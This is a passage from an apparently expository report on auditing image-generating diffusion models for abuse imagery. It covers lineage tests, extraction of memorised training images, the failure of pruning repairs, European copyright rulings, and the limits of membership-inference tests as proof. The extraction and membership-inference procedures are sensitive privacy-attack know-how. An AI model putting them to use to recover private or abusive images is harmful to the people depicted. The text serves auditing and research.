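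Somebody also has to find the models before they can be added to a list. Kale and colleagues note that this can mean visiting hidden sites dedicated to child abuse, which carries legal risks and a heavy psychological burden. Blocking a file on one platform does not remove the copies users already have. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that no reliable method exists to stop people from using and sharing those copies. They also list tracing the origins of modified models as an unsolved technical problem.

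### Testing whether one model descends from another

Researchers have made some progress on that problem. Fine-tuning usually changes a model only a little, so the fine-tuned model still resembles the original, even though the two files have unrelated hashes.

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolic, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test for whether one language model descends from another. The test gives both models the same prompts and checks whether their answers agree more often than those of unrelated models do. On a later collection of 176 language models, it identified 146 of 160 true descendants and wrongly flagged one of 2,400 unrelated pairs.

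Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, tested image models. They collected 30 versions of Stable Diffusion 2 as parents and made 200 children from them, half with LoRA and half with another popular fine-tuning method, DreamBooth. Their test needs the weights of both models and works like this:

1. The program subtracts the child's weights from the suspected parent's. It adds the difference to the weights from which the parent's own training began, which gives a third model that stands for what fine-tuning changed.
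2. It runs all three models on ordinary captioned photographs and records their internal responses.
3. A small network, trained on pairs whose relationship is known, combines the responses of the child and the third model. If the child really came from the parent, the combination should closely match the parent's responses.

The test identified at least 99% of the true children and wrongly flagged 2% of the unrelated models. If a platform received 10,000 uploads and ten of them descended from a listed model, the test would probably find all ten, but it would also flag about 200 unrelated models. The platform would need some other way to tell them apart.

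Similarity alone doesn't show which of two related models came first. *Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) solves this with a third model from the same family. If each model had only two weights, the parent might be at (0, 0), one child at (1, 0) and another at (0, 1). From the parent, the directions to the two children are at right angles, so the cosine of the angle between them is 0. From the first child, the directions to the parent and the other child are 45 degrees apart, so the cosine is about 0.71. The model with the lower cosine is probably the parent. Real models have far more weights, but the changes made by separate fine-tunings still tend to be nearly at right angles.

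Li and colleagues tested this method on 20 diffusion models from five families. It identified the original model in four of the five families and correctly determined which model was the parent and which the child in up to 90% of cases. It also worked on language models after Li and colleagues rounded the weights to eight bits or merged two descendants, changes that defeat a cryptographic hash. But it requires a known family and at least one extra relative, and they did not test it against deliberate tampering.

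Adapters are harder to identify, particularly for an investigator who has only the images. *Provenance Signatures for Low Rank Adaptations of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that two adapters for the same base model can produce very similar outputs. Its method is designed to tell them apart from their outputs alone, without assuming that the investigator knows every adapter in circulation.

If a test establishes that an uploaded model descends from another, and developers trained the parent model on an abuse image, the uploaded model's weights also derive partly from that image. Descent from a model on a CSAM list is a good reason to block an upload until someone has investigated it. Descent from Stable Diffusion is almost no evidence of harm, because a huge number of harmless models share that ancestor. If an offender fine-tunes a clean, popular base model on abuse images, the resulting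 model has no listed model in its ancestry. To detect it, a platform needs evidence of what the fine-tuning added, which some classifiers look for in the adapter's own weights.

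## Recovering memorised training images by sampling

A diffusion model's weights can store near-copies of a small share of its training images. An investigator can look for these copies by running the model many times and checking whether any output closely matches a training image, a method researchers call extraction. It tests for memorisation directly, and a match is also strong evidence that the model was trained on that image.

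### Searching Stable Diffusion for copies

Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, ran the best-known search of this kind on Stable Diffusion 1.4:

1. They computed embeddings for 160 million training images, used them to find near-duplicates, and picked the 350,000 images with the most duplicates.
2. They gave the model each image's caption 500 times, with different starting noise each time. This produced 175 million pictures.
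3. For each caption, they looked for a group of at least ten outputs in which every pair was nearly identical.
4. They ranked the groups by how closely their members agreed and compared them with the training images.

(Their 160 million training images are far fewer than the two billion in the earlier storage estimate, probably because the last stages of training used only a filtered part of the data.)

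The third step works because different starting noise normally produces a different picture. If ten of 500 outputs are nearly identical, the model has probably memorised one picture that goes with the caption. An investigator can do this step without the training images.

Nasr and colleagues recovered 94 training images by their numerical measure of closeness, and 109 once they included near-copies that they recognised by eye. That is about one in 3,200 of the images they tried. Photographs of a recognisable person made up 58% of the recovered images, and most of the others were products, logos or posters. The ranking identified 50 copies without a false alarm. When the cutoff was loosened to include every copy, more than half of the flagged images were still genuine copies.

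### How close is a copy?

Two pictures are almost never identical in every pixel, so any count of copies depends on how much difference the researchers allow. Nasr and colleagues treated each picture as a list of $d$ brightness and colour values between 0 and 1, and measured the distance between pictures $a$ and $b$ as

$$\ell(a,b) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}(a_i-b_i)^2}$$

An output counted as a copy if it was within 0.15 of a training image. For comparison, saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG moves it by about 0.02. A distance of 0.15 could mean that every pixel value is off by 0.15, or that 2.25% of the picture has turned from black to white while the rest is identical, since the square root of 0.0225 is 0.15.

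This measure can also give a small distance between unrelated pictures, for instance because they share a plain grey background. When Nasr and colleagues compared outputs with one another, they therefore cut each picture into 16 tiles and used only the largest distance between matching tiles. If the black-to-white change in the example were all in one tile, it would fill 36% of that tile, and the distance would rise from 0.15 to 0.6.

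A fixed distance threshold failed on CIFAR-10, a research collection of 50,000 tiny pictures. Nasr and colleagues trained 16 models on random halves of it and generated about a million images. With a strict threshold of 0.05, nearly all the "copies" were blue skies and green landscapes, which resemble many training images without copying any. So they divided the distance to the nearest training image by half the average distance to the 50 nearest. Suppose a generated sky is 0.06 from its nearest training image and 0.07 from the 50 nearest on average. Its score is 0.06 / 0.035, or about 1.7. A real copy might be 0.07 from its original but 0.2 from the 50 nearest on average, so its score is 0.07 / 0.1, or 0.7. The copy has the lower score even though it is further from its nearest match. By this measure, the models had reproduced 1,280 training images.

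Many later experiments use SSCD, a neural network that computes embeddings for detecting copies. Researchers commonly count one image as a copy of another if the similarity between their embeddings is above 0.7, where 1 is the maximum.

None of these measures counts a new picture of a person in the training data as memorised. When Nasr and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion for a photograph of Barack Obama, the result was recognisable, but the closest training images they found were all more than 0.3 away. A model could likewise generate new, recognisable images of an abused child and still pass a test for memorised copies.

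### Duplicates, large models and unusual pictures

Most of the images that Nasr and colleagues recovered from Stable Diffusion had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training data. One hundred copies are less than one in a million of the training images, so repetition can matter even when a picture is rare. But the researchers searched only heavily duplicated images, so the result doesn't rule out memorisation of the others.

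To test the effect of duplication more directly, they removed 5,275 near-duplicates from CIFAR-10 and trained a model on the rest. The number of recovered images fell by 23%, from 1,280 to 986. They expected a bigger effect in large web datasets, where copying was more strongly correlated with duplication.

Imagen, a Google model, has 2 billion weights, more than twice as many as Stable Diffusion. It reproduced 23 of the 1,000 images with the most duplicates. This rate isn't comparable with Stable Diffusion's one in 3,200, because the Stable Diffusion search went much further down the list, to images with fewer duplicates.

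A better comparison of Imagen and Stable Diffusion uses unusual images. Nasr and colleagues chose images whose embeddings were far from those of their nearest neighbours. Imagen reproduced three of its 500 most unusual images. Each of the three appeared only once in its training data, so a model can memorise an image that has no duplicates. Stable Diffusion reproduced none of its 10,000 most unusual images. Imagen's larger size may explain the difference, but its developers also trained it for longer and on less data, and the experiment can't separate these causes.

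Some pictures also seem easier to memorise than others. Nasr and colleagues ran the CIFAR-10 search on a generative adversarial network, an older type of image generator that learns in a very different way. The network reproduced 361 training images, and the diffusion models had reproduced 244 of these among their 1,280. If both types of model had memorised images at random, only about ten would have overlapped.

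Given these results, base models trained on LAION's dataset probably memorised few abuse images through repetition. LAION's clean-up found 2,236 suspect links in total, so at most 22 pictures could have had 100 exact copies each. However, exact matching misses resized copies, and the Imagen result shows that memorisation doesn't always require repetition.

Fine-tuning on a few dozen pictures is more worrying. *Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which LoRA adapters memorised more strongly as their rank rose. A higher rank gives an adapter more numbers to store detail in. A 25 MB adapter trained on 50 photographs has about 500,000 bytes per photograph, roughly fifteen times the size of a compressed picture in Stable Diffusion.

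### Copying in newer models

Newer models probably memorise fewer images. Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2025), in *Finding DoRI*, attribute this to developers choosing their training data more carefully and removing duplicates. But nobody can give a comparable figure for newer models, because Stable Diffusion 1.4, released in 2022, is still the only model with a comprehensive public list of prompts known to produce copies.

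Removing duplicates also doesn't stop every kind of copying. Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, recovered training images from Stable Diffusion 2.0, DeepFloyd and Midjourney v4. Some were what Webster calls template copies, in which the model reproduces most of a training image but changes part of it, such as the fabric of a sofa in a shop's photograph. Systems trained on deduplicated data still produced such copies. A shop may publish the same photograph with twenty fabrics, and a program looking for duplicates might keep all twenty.

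Template copies are hard to count because a comparison of whole pictures also measures the parts that changed. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Local Memorization in Diffusion Models via Bright Ending Attention*, found that existing detection methods did much worse when a model had copied only a region of an image. A new model with a low count of whole-image copies may therefore still do a fair amount of partial copying. The same study found that, in the last step of sampling, the cross-attention layers link copied regions unusually strongly to the end of the prompt, which can help locate those regions.

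### Copies that survive a repair

A developer who finds a memorised image might try to remove it without retraining the whole model. One approach, pruning, sets the few weights that seem responsible to zero. Kowalczuk and colleagues tested two pruning methods, NeMo and Wanda, on images that Stable Diffusion was known to copy. They first used the original prompts, then searched for other inputs, including ones that no ordinary prompt would produce. They counted an image as still memorised if at least one of ten outputs passed the SSCD threshold of 0.7.

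| Model and pruning method | Images copied with the original prompts | Images copied after the wider search |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, NeMo | 20% | 99% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, Wanda | 0% | 72% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0, NeMo | 6% | 100% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0, Wanda | 0% | 53% |

Most of the memorised images were still in the weights after pruning with Wanda, even though the original prompts no longer reproduced any of them. Pruning had mainly broken the link between each caption and its picture.

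An input found by an unrestricted search can be long and detailed, so the search might be putting the picture into the input instead of finding it in the weights. Kowalczuk and colleagues checked this by running the same search for images that the model hadn't memorised. It recovered at most 2% of them, and getting the model to reproduce an arbitrary picture took more than ten times as much searching. This is good evidence that the memorised copies came from the weights, but it depends on limiting the search, because with enough searching almost any picture would count as "memorised".

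Pruning fails because the memorised copy isn't in one place. Kowalczuk and colleagues ran 100 searches for inputs that reproduce a single image, each from a random starting point. Every search succeeded, and the inputs remained widely scattered. When they applied a pruning method to different inputs for the same image, it often identified different weights to remove. Pruning ten times as many weights with Wanda removed the copies but badly damaged the model's other images.

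Methods that erase a whole concept, such as nudity, did no better. The wider search still recovered 97% of the memorised images after one such method and 98% after another. A developer who has blocked a type of content may therefore still be distributing specific images of it.

The successful repair fine-tuned every weight in the model against many different inputs for each memorised image. It left 2% of the copies in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 6% in version 2.0, without making the models' pictures worse. The test used the same kind of search as the repair, so a different search might still find more copies. The repair also requires the developer to have the memorised image, and developers generally can't hold CSAM. Training a new model on cleaned data would therefore be more realistic for an abuse image.

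### Why an empty search proves little

When a search recovers a distinctive photograph, that photograph was almost certainly in the training data, though possibly as a cropped version or another model's copy. This is less certain for plain pictures, such as the blue skies.

Failing to recover an image is much weaker evidence about the training data than recovering one. Nearly every CIFAR-10 image was in the training data of at least one of the 16 models, but the search recovered only about 2.5% of them. An investigator who took a failed search as proof that an image was absent would have been wrong about nearly all the rest.

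Limited sampling is part of the problem. Suppose a model reproduces an image in 1% of its outputs for the right caption. About five of 500 outputs would then be copies, but the rule of Nasr and colleagues requires ten, and the chance of getting at least ten is only about 3%. If the model reproduced the image in 4% of its outputs, the chance would be over 99%. A search can therefore be almost certain to find the most strongly memorised images and to miss weaker ones.

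This also assumes that the investigator knows the right caption. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that earlier extraction work relied on aids such as known prompts, access to the training set, or several models trained on different parts of the data. An investigator with only a downloaded weights file may have none of these. Even the right caption can fail to produce an image that is still in the weights, as the pruning results show.

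An investigator who already has an image can test whether a model was trained on it without generating any new images, by measuring how well the model removes noise from it.

### Checking outputs against a hash list

An investigator without the training set could use a hash list of known abuse images instead. They would generate pictures, compute each one's perceptual hash and compare it with the list. A confirmed match would show that the model had memorised a listed image. Accidental matches are more likely in a sample on the scale of 175 million pictures, so the result would be most convincing if several outputs matched the same hash.

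A hash list is also likely to cover memorised images better than other training images. The images that recur most often online are the most likely to be repeated in a model's training data, and analysts are probably also most likely to have listed them.

If no output matches a listed image, the investigator learns very little. The model may have memorised an image that isn't on the list, or copied a victim's face into an otherwise new picture. A model trained on none of the listed images could also pass this check and still generate new abuse images.

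Few people could lawfully run this check. Under the mainly American rules that Kale and colleagues describe, only law enforcement may generate CSAM, so even a hotline such as NCMEC can't lawfully test whether a model reproduces the images the hotline holds. A police force that is allowed to run the test may lack the money or technical staff. Hashing the outputs automatically would spare people from looking at them, but somebody would still have to generate them deliberately.

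### Does a model contain what it can reproduce?

Engineers and lawyers still dispute whether a model "contains" its training data, and Nasr and colleagues said their results don't settle the question. In November 2025, courts in London and Munich gave opposite answers in two copyright cases decided a week apart.

The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over Stable Diffusion. Tobitt (2025) reports that Getty dropped a key part of its case during the trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. Getty still argued that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability AI had brought into the country. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected this argument in the High Court's *Getty Images -v- Stability AI* (2025). According to Mondaq, she accepted that something intangible can be an "article" under the copyright statute, but held that an infringing copy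 must be or contain a reproduction of the work. Sidley's *The UK’s First Copyright vs. AI Decision* quotes her conclusion that the model "has never consisted of or contained a copy" of Getty's works.

The court did not have to resolve the technical dispute because, as the law firm Paul Weiss notes, both sides agreed that the weights store no visual information from the training data. That is hard to reconcile with the 109 near-copies from Stable Diffusion 1.4, unless "store" has a very narrow meaning. According to Burges Salmon, another law firm, Getty argued instead that the model was an infringing copy because making its weights in the UK would have infringed copyright, whether or not they held any pictures.

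Getty received permission to appeal in December 2025. According to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*, it was to ask the Court of Appeal in 2026 to find Stability AI liable. The appeal depends on whether something must store an actual copy of a work to be an infringing copy, so Getty could win without the court finding that Stable Diffusion memorised a photograph.

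In Munich, the music rights society GEMA sued OpenAI because ChatGPT could reproduce song lyrics. The regional court's judgment, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), accepted simple extraction as evidence, so a court may conclude that a model has memorised a text if a plain prompt produces output that matches the original. The court held that memorised lyrics in the model are a reproduction under German copyright law because a user can make them perceptible again. As CMS's *GEMA vs. OpenAI* explains, it did not matter that the lyrics exist only as probability values spread across many parameters. Germany's exception for text and data mining did not help OpenAI either. According to Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*, the court applied it to the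 copying needed to assemble training data but not to the training itself.

Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending at Munich's higher regional court. Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* (2026) reports that the lower court ruled the same way again on 31 July 2026, largely in GEMA's favour, against the AI music generator Suno. The text published by Gesetze Bayern (2026) treats storing songs in a model in Germany "in the form of parameters" as a separate act of copying. An adviser to the EU's highest court has suggested that Google could be liable when its Gemini model gives infringing answers, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*, but this leaves open what the model's weights contain.

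On the technical question, the Munich court has the stronger argument, at least for works that a model reproduces. A ten-word caption carries far too little information to specify a photograph, and the starting noise is random, so if the same caption keeps producing the same photograph, the details must come from the weights. A compressed image file doesn't look like a picture either until a program decodes it. But this reasoning applies only to images a model has memorised, and doesn't show that Stable Diffusion contains all the pictures its developers trained it on.

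Neither court had to consider abuse images. Their copyright judgments don't decide whether it is illegal to possess weights that can reproduce one, because that is a question of criminal law.

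## Testing whether a particular image was in the training data

Training a diffusion model lowers its denoising loss on the training images, so the model should remove noise from those images slightly better than from similar images that weren't in the data. Membership inference relies on this difference. An investigator who has both the model and an image measures the model's loss on that image to judge whether the image was in the training data.

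The idea predates image generators. In 2008, geneticists showed that they could tell from a pooled DNA sample whether a particular person had contributed to it. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) applied the idea to machine learning in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, testing classifiers they had trained through Google's and Amazon's commercial services. Most later research treats the test as a privacy attack, but an auditor can use the same method.

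### From a loss threshold to a likelihood ratio

Membership inference is a hypothesis test whose null hypothesis is that the image was not in the training data. The investigator computes a score from the model and the image, and flags the image as training data if the score passes a threshold. The true positive rate is the share of training images that the test flags, and the false positive rate is the share of other images that it flags. A stricter threshold lowers both.

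The simplest test flags an image as training data if the model's loss on it is below a fixed value. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) tried this on a classifier (a network that labels images) trained on half of CIFAR-10. The test was right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where its membership predictions should have been most reliable, it was right only 48% of the time. Among the 1% with the highest loss, it correctly identified every image as a non-member.

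Low loss is poor evidence of membership because some pictures are easy for any model. A plain blue sky will have a low loss whether or not it was in the training data. The investigator needs to know whether the loss is low for that particular image, and Carlini and colleagues designed the likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA) to find out:

1. The investigator trains many reference models of the same type as the target, half of them with the image in their training data and half without it.
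2. They compute each reference model's score $s$ on the image. For each half, they find the mean $\mu$ and the variance $\sigma^2$ and fit a normal curve.
3. They compute the target model's score and divide the height of the "in" curve at that score by the height of the "out" curve.

$$\Lambda = \frac{\mathcal{N}(s;\,\mu_{\text{in}},\sigma^2_{\text{in}})}{\mathcal{N}(s;\,\mu_{\text{out}},\sigma^2_{\text{out}})}$$

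If $\Lambda$ is 20, the score is 20 times as likely from a model trained on the image as from one that wasn't. For a classifier, the score is a rescaled version of the model's confidence in the correct label. The same formula works with a diffusion model's loss, as in this example with invented numbers:

| Image | Mean loss, trained with it | Mean loss, trained without it | Standard deviation | Target's loss | $\Lambda$ |
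|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual photograph | 0.080 | 0.100 | 0.010 | 0.075 | 20 |
| Blue sky | 0.028 | 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 1.1 |

The model's loss on the sky image is a third of its loss on the photograph, so a simple loss threshold would flag the sky first. But LiRA gives almost no evidence that the sky image was in the training data, because models trained without it do nearly as well on it.

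On CIFAR-10, with 256 reference models and a false positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA identified 8.4% of the training images, while the simple threshold identified 0.0%. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports that researchers still widely regard LiRA as the best test at very low false positive rates for investigators who can observe only a model's outputs.

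### Why average accuracy is misleading

Carlini and colleagues compare two imaginary tests. One identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses about everyone else. The other is right about any given person 50.05% of the time. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first could support an accusation. AUROC, which averages over all thresholds, also hides the difference, because the first test would score only about 0.51.

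They therefore recommend reporting the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, such as 0.1%. A test that guesses at random flags members and non-members equally often, so its true positive rate equals its false positive rate. A test that finds 1% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1% does ten times better than chance.

### Choosing the noise level

For a diffusion model, the basic score is the denoising loss. It depends partly on the random noise added to the image, so the investigator repeats the measurement with fresh noise and averages the results. They also have to choose how much noise to add.

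Dubiński, Kowalczuk and colleagues (2024) explain in *CDI* that, in early experiments, members and non-members differed most clearly at step 100, on a scale that typically runs to 1,000. Below step 50, the noisy image is so close to the original that predicting the noise is too easy, and above step 300 the task is too hard. With Stable Diffusion's noise schedule, the noisy image at step 100 combines the original at about 95% strength with noise at about 32%, so the picture is still plainly visible.

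Other tests combine measurements at several levels. One called PIA compares the model's prediction for the clean image with its prediction at step 200, which should agree more closely for a member. *DIME* (Do and Alabi, 2026) derives a test from the formula for the ideal denoiser, which outputs a weighted average of the training images. If a member has no close neighbours in the training data, that average is almost the image itself. A non-member can also be close to the average if it sits in the middle of many similar training images, so DIME also measures how spread out the contributing images are.

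DIME needs as few as two runs of the network. On CIFAR-10, it identified up to three times as many training images as earlier tests at a false positive rate of 1%. All the datasets in the experiments were research collections, far smaller than the billions of images used to train a commercial generator.

### Results on large models

LiRA is hard to use on a large model because the investigator has to train the reference models. Dubiński and colleagues put the cost of training Stable Diffusion at $600,000. At that price, 256 reference models would cost about $154 million.

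Nobody seems to have done this with an image generator, but Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) did something comparable with text in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They trained more than 4,000 language models with between 10 million and 1 billion weights, using up to 100 million pieces of text. For each target model, they had 128 reference models with the same design and training procedure, and they knew exactly which texts were in its training data, advantages that few real investigators could hope for.

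When Hayes and colleagues trained the models in the usual way, with one pass through the data, LiRA's AUROC stayed below 0.7. It was 0.699 for a model with 85 million weights and 0.553 for the largest one. Repeating the data made membership easier to detect, and one model's AUROC reached 0.797 after ten passes. For many texts, LiRA's verdict could also change with the order in which the model received its training data.

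In the same study, LiRA, one of the best available tests, was wrong about more than a quarter of the 1,000 texts it rated most likely to be in one model's training data. Of these, 713 were in the training data and 287 were not. Picking 1,000 texts at random would have found about 500, because half of all the candidate texts were in the training data.

None of the 713 correctly identified texts was practical to extract. For the easiest one, an investigator would have needed more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of getting the model to reproduce it. Membership inference can therefore detect items that a model was trained on but did not memorise, which is its main advantage over extraction.

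Tests on image generators have done no better. Dubiński and colleagues applied four of them to eight diffusion models trained on public research datasets. At a false positive rate of 1%, the test based on denoising loss identified 1.6% of the training images on average, and PIA, the best of the four, identified 2.2%.

Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-box Membership Inference Attacks on the Pre-training Data of Image-generation Models*, tested Stable Diffusion versions 1.2 to 1.5. A test using only the model's loss had an AUROC between 0.52 and 0.54. Their own test reached about 0.66, and at a false positive rate of 5% it identified 14% to 17% of the training images. It rewords an image's caption, generates pictures from the new captions and measures how closely they resemble the original. If the model learned to associate the caption with that image, small changes in wording should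 have little effect on the pictures it generates.

This test needs only the pictures a model generates, so it can also work on closed models, and Qi and colleagues report good results on DALL-E 3, Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o. But the images they treated as "members" of those models' training data came from LAION's dataset. The companies don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't check that these images were in it. For an abuse image, an investigator would also have to generate pictures from a description of the abuse. Measuring the loss doesn't require this, which is its main legal advantage.

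Fine-tuned models are easier to test because they usually memorise more of their small training sets, and because an investigator can compare the model's loss on the image with its base model's.

### Tests that detected the wrong difference

Some earlier studies reported much better results on Stable Diffusion. They typically took members from LAION and non-members from MS-COCO, a research collection of everyday scenes. Images from the two collections look different, so a test could tell them apart without detecting membership.

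Liang and You (2024), in *Real-World Benchmarks Make Membership Inference Attacks Fail on Diffusion Models*, measured how much this mattered. They ran the same tests on Stable Diffusion 1.5 twice, first with non-members from MS-COCO and then with non-members from LAION's own collection. The table gives the share of members that three tests found at a false positive rate of 0.1%:

| Test | Non-members from MS-COCO | Non-members from LAION |
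|---|---|---|
| SecMI | 13.6% | 0.2% |
| PIA | 17.8% | 0.2% |
| PFAMI | 10.5% | 0.3% |

Each comparison used 2,500 members, so 0.2% means five images. At this false positive rate, guessing would have found two or three.

Liang and You also trained an ordinary image classifier to tell the two sets apart without running Stable Diffusion. On new images from LAION and MS-COCO, it flagged 90% of the members and 12% of the non-members. The classifier had no information about the model, so it can only have learned how the two collections differ. When both sets came from LAION, it flagged 46% of the members and 39% of the non-members.

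Researchers also often tested small models after hundreds of passes through the training data, which exaggerates memorisation. Stable Diffusion's developers went through most of their data about once. *Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models* (2023) had already warned that experiments on fine-tuned models could lead to false conclusions, and supplied the matched LAION images that Liang and You used. *Noise Aggregation Analysis Driven by Small-Noise Injection* (2025) still follows the older practice, comparing 1,000 LAION images with 1,000 from MS-COCO.

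Comparing a model's loss on abuse images with its loss on ordinary family photographs does not show whether the abuse images were in the training data, because the losses might differ due to the images' lighting, age or subject. A fair comparison requires other abuse images of the same kind that were definitely not in the training data.

Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that membership inference tests often flag images that merely resemble a training image. They imagine a court case in which an auditor's opponent points out how often the test fails on such images. Abuse images often come in series, so a test might flag one photograph because the model was trained on another from the same series. That would still matter to a survivor, but it wouldn't show that the developer had used the photograph in question.

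### Pooling many images

A weak signal from one image can become a strong one when an investigator averages over many. Suppose that the scores of members are better than those of non-members by half a standard deviation. A random member would then have a better score than a random non-member only about 64% of the time, similar to the best results on Stable Diffusion. But with 70 images of each kind, chance would typically move the difference between the two averages by only

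$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{70}+\frac{1}{70}} \approx 0.17$$

standard deviations. A difference of 0.5 is about three times that, and chance alone would produce one that large only about once in 650 tries.

Dubiński and colleagues built their method, Copyrighted Data Identification (CDI), on this principle. They intend it for people such as photographers who suspect that a developer trained a model on their work:

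1. The photographer provides published pictures, which may have been in the training data, and unpublished ones, which can't have been.
2. A neutral third party runs the model on all of them and records several membership signals for each picture.
3. The third party uses part of each set to train a small scoring model, which learns how to combine the signals.
4. It scores the remaining pictures and applies a t-test, a standard check of whether the difference between two averages could be due to chance.

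In experiments, CDI identified training data with more than 99% confidence from as few as 70 images, with no false positives. Qi and colleagues likewise found that their test's AUROC rose above 0.95 when it judged sets of 30 images instead of single ones.

CDI assumes that the published and unpublished pictures are random samples from the same source. This may well be false, because photographers usually publish their best work. Pooling makes any such difference as easy to detect as membership. If the published pictures score half a standard deviation better because they are sharper, the test will report the same high confidence as it would for membership.

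In *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data*, Łapacz, Pawlak and colleagues (2026) try to do without unpublished pictures, which they say are rarely available in real disputes. They use a different type of image generator to make a variation of each suspect picture, and treat these variations as non-members. Because generated pictures have small flaws, the researchers also pass the suspect pictures through the generator's compression and decoding steps to add similar flaws. They then estimate what fraction of the suspect pictures the developer used.

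For most of the five models they tested, the estimate was off by less than 10 percentage points on average. The procedure took about 42 minutes of processor time for 1,000 pictures, whereas training one reference model for the same target would have taken more than 1,500 hours. Only one of the five models was a diffusion model. They also left out cases where the developer had used none of the pictures, so the experiments measure how well the method estimates the amount of use, but not how often it would wrongly indicate that a developer had used them. Making the variations for abuse images would mean creating new abuse imagery.

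### The case against membership inference as proof

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that these problems can't be solved by building better tests. Their argument has four steps:

1. To convince a court or another third party, an accuser has to show that the test has a low false positive rate.
2. The relevant rate is the probability that the test would flag this image if the developer had trained the model without it.
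3. Measuring that probability would require training new versions of the model without the image. Outsiders don't know the rest of the training data or the exact procedure, and couldn't afford to do it anyway.
4. Every substitute that researchers have proposed measures something else.

Researchers usually estimate the false positive rate by running one model on many images that weren't in its training data. But a model may have an unusually low loss on a particular image it wasn't trained on. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an image on which half of all models trained without it would have a very low loss. A test that flags low loss would have a 50% false positive rate for that image, even if it never flagged any of the others.

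One way to find images that were not in the training data is to use those published after the developer collected it, but newer images differ from older ones, just as MS-COCO differs from LAION. Comparing images from just before and just after the collection date reduces this difference. However, this works only for images published around that time, and developers' stated dates are often unreliable.

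The third is to compare a published work with unpublished alternatives, as CDI does. These can differ in quality, and publication itself can also affect the rest of the training data. Suppose that J. K. Rowling had picked Harry Potter's name at random from a list that also included "Leo Osborne". A model trained on none of her books would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability, because it would have learned the name from reviews, news and fan sites. Similarly, people can post crops or edited copies of an abuse image, and a model trained on those could test positive for the original even if it was never in the training data.

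Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence. One is a canary, a random marker that the owner hides in the work before publishing it. Suppose that a newspaper picks one code at random out of 1,000 and hides it in a web page. If the developer didn't train on the page, the model has no reason to favour that code, so it's equally likely to have any rank when the newspaper sorts all 1,000 by the model's loss. The probability that it ranks among the best ten is 1%. In general, with $N$ possible codes and a cutoff at rank $k$,

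$$\text{false positive rate} \le \frac{k}{N}$$

The newspaper can calculate this bound without knowing what else is in the training data. The second kind is a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that the owner adds to their data and later looks for in the model's output. The third is extraction, which means recovering a copy of the data from the model. This is evidence of training because a model is very unlikely to reproduce a long text or a detailed picture by chance. Owners have to add canaries and watermarks before publication, so a survivor whose images are already circulating can use only extraction.

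CDI and the method of Łapacz and colleagues were published after this argument and address parts of it. CDI adds a formal statistical test, and Łapacz and colleagues replace the unpublished works. Neither method measures how the same model would have behaved without the suspect images, so the second and third steps of the argument still hold. CDI's experiments produced no false positives, which is encouraging, but they used models whose training data the researchers knew.

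The argument is convincing when someone wants to prove an accusation, but membership inference still has other uses. Zhang and colleagues approve of it when the investigator controls the training, and as a way to choose which possible copies to check by hand. A regulator could also use a positive result as a reason to ask a developer for its training records, because such a request doesn't require a guaranteed false positive rate.

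### How much a positive result is worth

Suppose that an investigator somehow knew the error rates. The test finds 5% of members and has a false positive rate of 0.1%, which is far better than any of the matched tests on Stable Diffusion. Before testing, they think that there is a 1% chance that the image was in the training data. If the test flags it, the probability becomes

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.05}{0.01 \times 0.05 + 0.99 \times 0.001} \approx 0.34$$

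Out of 100,000 such images, 1,000 would be in the training data, and the test would flag 50 of them. It would also flag 99 of the 99,000 images that were not in the training data, so about two out of three flagged images would be false alarms. A negative result would lower the probability that an image was in the training data only from 1% to 0.95%.

If the real false positive rate were 1%, a positive result would raise the probability that the image was in the training data to only 5%. This is why it matters that nobody can measure that rate. With the error rates Qi and colleagues found on Stable Diffusion 1.4, the probability would be about 3%.

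The result also depends on the starting probability, and 1% may be too high. When LAION cleaned its dataset, about 14 million hashes from the Canadian Centre for Child Protection matched only 1,129 links. That is less than one match per 10,000 hashes, although exact matching would have missed altered copies. If this rate is the starting probability for an image picked at random from the list, a positive result from the same hypothetical test raises it to only about 0.4%. The probability after a positive result is much higher when there is already a specific reason for suspicion, such as a record that the image was on a website from which the developer collected data. If the starting probability is 50%, a positive result raises it to 98%.

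### Why a hash list can't drive the test

All these tests require the image itself. Measuring the loss, for example, requires giving the model a noisy copy of the image, but most companies that might want to audit a model for known abuse images may hold only the hashes.

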